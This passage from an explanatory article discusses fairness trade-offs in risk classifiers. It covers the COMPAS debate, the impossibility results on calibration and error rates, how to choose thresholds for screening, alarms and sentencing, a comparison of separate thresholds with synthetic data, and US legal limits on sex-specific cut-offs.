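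The same mathematical identity explains two different patterns in COMPAS. Error rates were nearly equal for men and women, but precision differed. Precision was about equal for Black and white defendants, but 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended, and Chouldechova shows that the error rates therefore had to differ. ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates differed by race, and the company that made it defended it because its precision was about equal for both groups.

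Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with the event have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the event have the same average score in both groups.

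All three conditions can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. In the single-measurement example, the classifier that infers sex is calibrated for both sexes, but its average score is 47% for men with the event and 33% for women with it.

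### Which measure to equalise

The choice depends mainly on what happens to the people whom the classifier flags.

In screening, a flag usually leads to a further test, and missing someone who is ill is the worst mistake. Equal sensitivity gives a woman with the disease the same chance of being flagged as a man with it. But Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equal error rates applies here, because the hospital in the example would examine a woman with a 15% risk and not a man with a 25% risk.

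Their alternative is to base the threshold on the consequences of each mistake, as in the ovarian tumour example. The threshold equals the loss from flagging a healthy person divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from missing an event. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the disease being rarer in women is not in itself a reason for a different threshold. In the example, the lower threshold for women finds 23 more events but raises 91 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed event is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. But if that is equally true for men, their threshold should be lower too.

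Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that thresholds may differ when the consequences differ, for instance if a follow-up test were more dangerous for one sex. They also mention limited resources and decisions that affect people other than the person concerned.

Precision matters more for alarms in a hospital ward, because staff must decide how quickly to respond to each one. If 60% of men's alarms and 36% of women's were correct, nurses might learn to take women's alarms less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that if the same score means a different risk in each group, the person using it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. But equal precision in the example means finding only 38% of women's events, so a ward that wanted to avoid missed emergencies might do better to accept unequal precision and tell staff about it.

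When a flag leads to punishment or detention, false positives do the most direct harm, which is an argument for equal false positive rates. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which people above the threshold receive a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups then differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 100 days, and the false positive rates were 4.7% for men and 1.5% for women, men who would not reoffend would receive sentences 3.2 days longer on average than women who would not reoffend. Chouldechova limits this argument to penalties, since some tools use a high risk score to offer people extra help.

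Corbett-Davies and Goel also prefer a single threshold here, applied to accurate estimates of risk. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain only people with at least a 50% risk of committing one. When a score overstates women's risk, as COMPAS does, this rule requires a higher score cut-off for women, even though the error rates for men and women are already nearly equal.

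The data alone cannot settle the disagreement. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical scores, outcomes and group labels. In one, the score relies on group membership itself. In the other, it relies on a real cause of the outcome, such as income, that differs between the groups. Many people would consider only the first situation unfair, but no test that uses just the scores, outcomes and labels can tell the two apart.

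### Thresholds compared with synthetic records

Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared separate thresholds with SMOTE and with CT-GAN, a neural network that learns to generate artificial records. The thresholds differed by sex in a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted, and by race in a dataset about income. Gittlin measured the balanced accuracy of seven kinds of classifier. The table shows four of them on the credit data.

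| Classifier | Original data | SMOTE | CT-GAN | Original data, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Random forest | 65.7% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 65.7% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.2% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Separate thresholds did best for every classifier except nearest neighbours. They helped much less when added to SMOTE's data. Gradient boosting, for example, rose only from 67.4% to 67.6%. Gittlin concludes that thresholds and synthetic records have largely the same effect.

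The experiment gives little evidence about gaps between men and women, however. It didn't test a single, carefully chosen threshold for everyone, so the improvement may come from choosing a better threshold rather than from having two. There was also hardly any gap to close, since balanced accuracy with gradient boosting on the original data was 65.7% overall and 65.5% for the worse-off sex. Events were also fairly common, with about four non-events per event, compared with 11 in the invented dataset. Gittlin acknowledges that synthetic records might help more when events are rarer.

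### Recorded sex and small numbers

A system with separate thresholds needs each person's sex to make a decision. The method of Hardt and colleagues assumes that this information is correct, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) deals with cases where it is not. Suppose an image classifier infers sex correctly, but the hospital's records are wrong for one person in ten. With thresholds of 30% for men and 14% for women, sensitivity would be about 64% for men and 61% for women instead of 63% for both. This gap is small, but a woman with a 20% risk would go unflagged if the hospital had recorded her as a man. The hospital would also have to decide which threshold to use for intersex and transgender patients, for whom neither may be right.

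The other practical difficulty is that the validation set may contain too few events. Hardt and colleagues assume that the developer knows the true error rates, so they ignore the error from estimating them in small samples. A validation set containing a fifth of the invented dataset has about 24 women and 140 men with the event. If the developer sets each threshold to detect 63% of these events, the true sensitivity will have a standard error of about 9 percentage points for women and 4 for men. On average, a gap of about 8 points would therefore remain, in favor of either women or men. This is smaller than the original gap of 19 points, but if the original gap had been 5 points, separate thresholds would probably have widened it.

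Bin Tareaf and colleagues had enough data to avoid this. Each validation set included roughly 1,500 women with a past heart attack, and the remaining gap of 1.3 points is about as large as chance alone would produce.

With fewer events, a developer could instead equalise the false positive rate, which for women can be estimated from the 576 without the event in the invented dataset's validation set. This would reduce the standard error of women's sensitivity from about 9 points to about 3. But this approach equalises sensitivity only if the classifier separates events from non-events equally well in both sexes, which is hard to verify with 24 events.

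### Legal limits in the United States

Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests. The rule, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2(l), also bars them from adjusting scores or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both hiring and promotion, so a company that used software to score applicants probably could not close a gap by giving women a lower threshold.

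A single cut-off can also be unlawful. Under the same section, if a test puts women at a disadvantage, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Otherwise, the employer would have to change the test or choose a different cut-off for everyone.

Courts have allowed some differences in physical tests. In 2009 the FBI required male trainees to do at least 30 push-ups and female trainees at least 14. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which argues the government's side, the FBI had set each minimum at one standard deviation below the average for that sex in a pilot study. A male trainee who failed five times, doing 25 to 29 push-ups each time, sued and won in the district court.

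The appeals court overturned that ruling in 2016. It held that an employer may use different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes, according to Justia's summary of *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016). Levin's *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII* (2018) notes that it was the first federal appeals court to consider the question directly. The reasoning depends on physical differences in strength and speed, so it would probably not extend to software that scores CVs or interviews.

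The ban on different cut-offs applies only to employment, so it does not cover a hospital's screening programme. Lenders face a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination by sex. A bank that used sex-specific thresholds like those in Gittlin's experiment would risk breaking it.

In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts examine government decisions based explicitly on sex especially closely, but may still allow them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that treated men and women differently, because this made its scores more accurate. The defendant had argued that using gender violated his right to due process. The court did not rule on whether it also violated equal protection.
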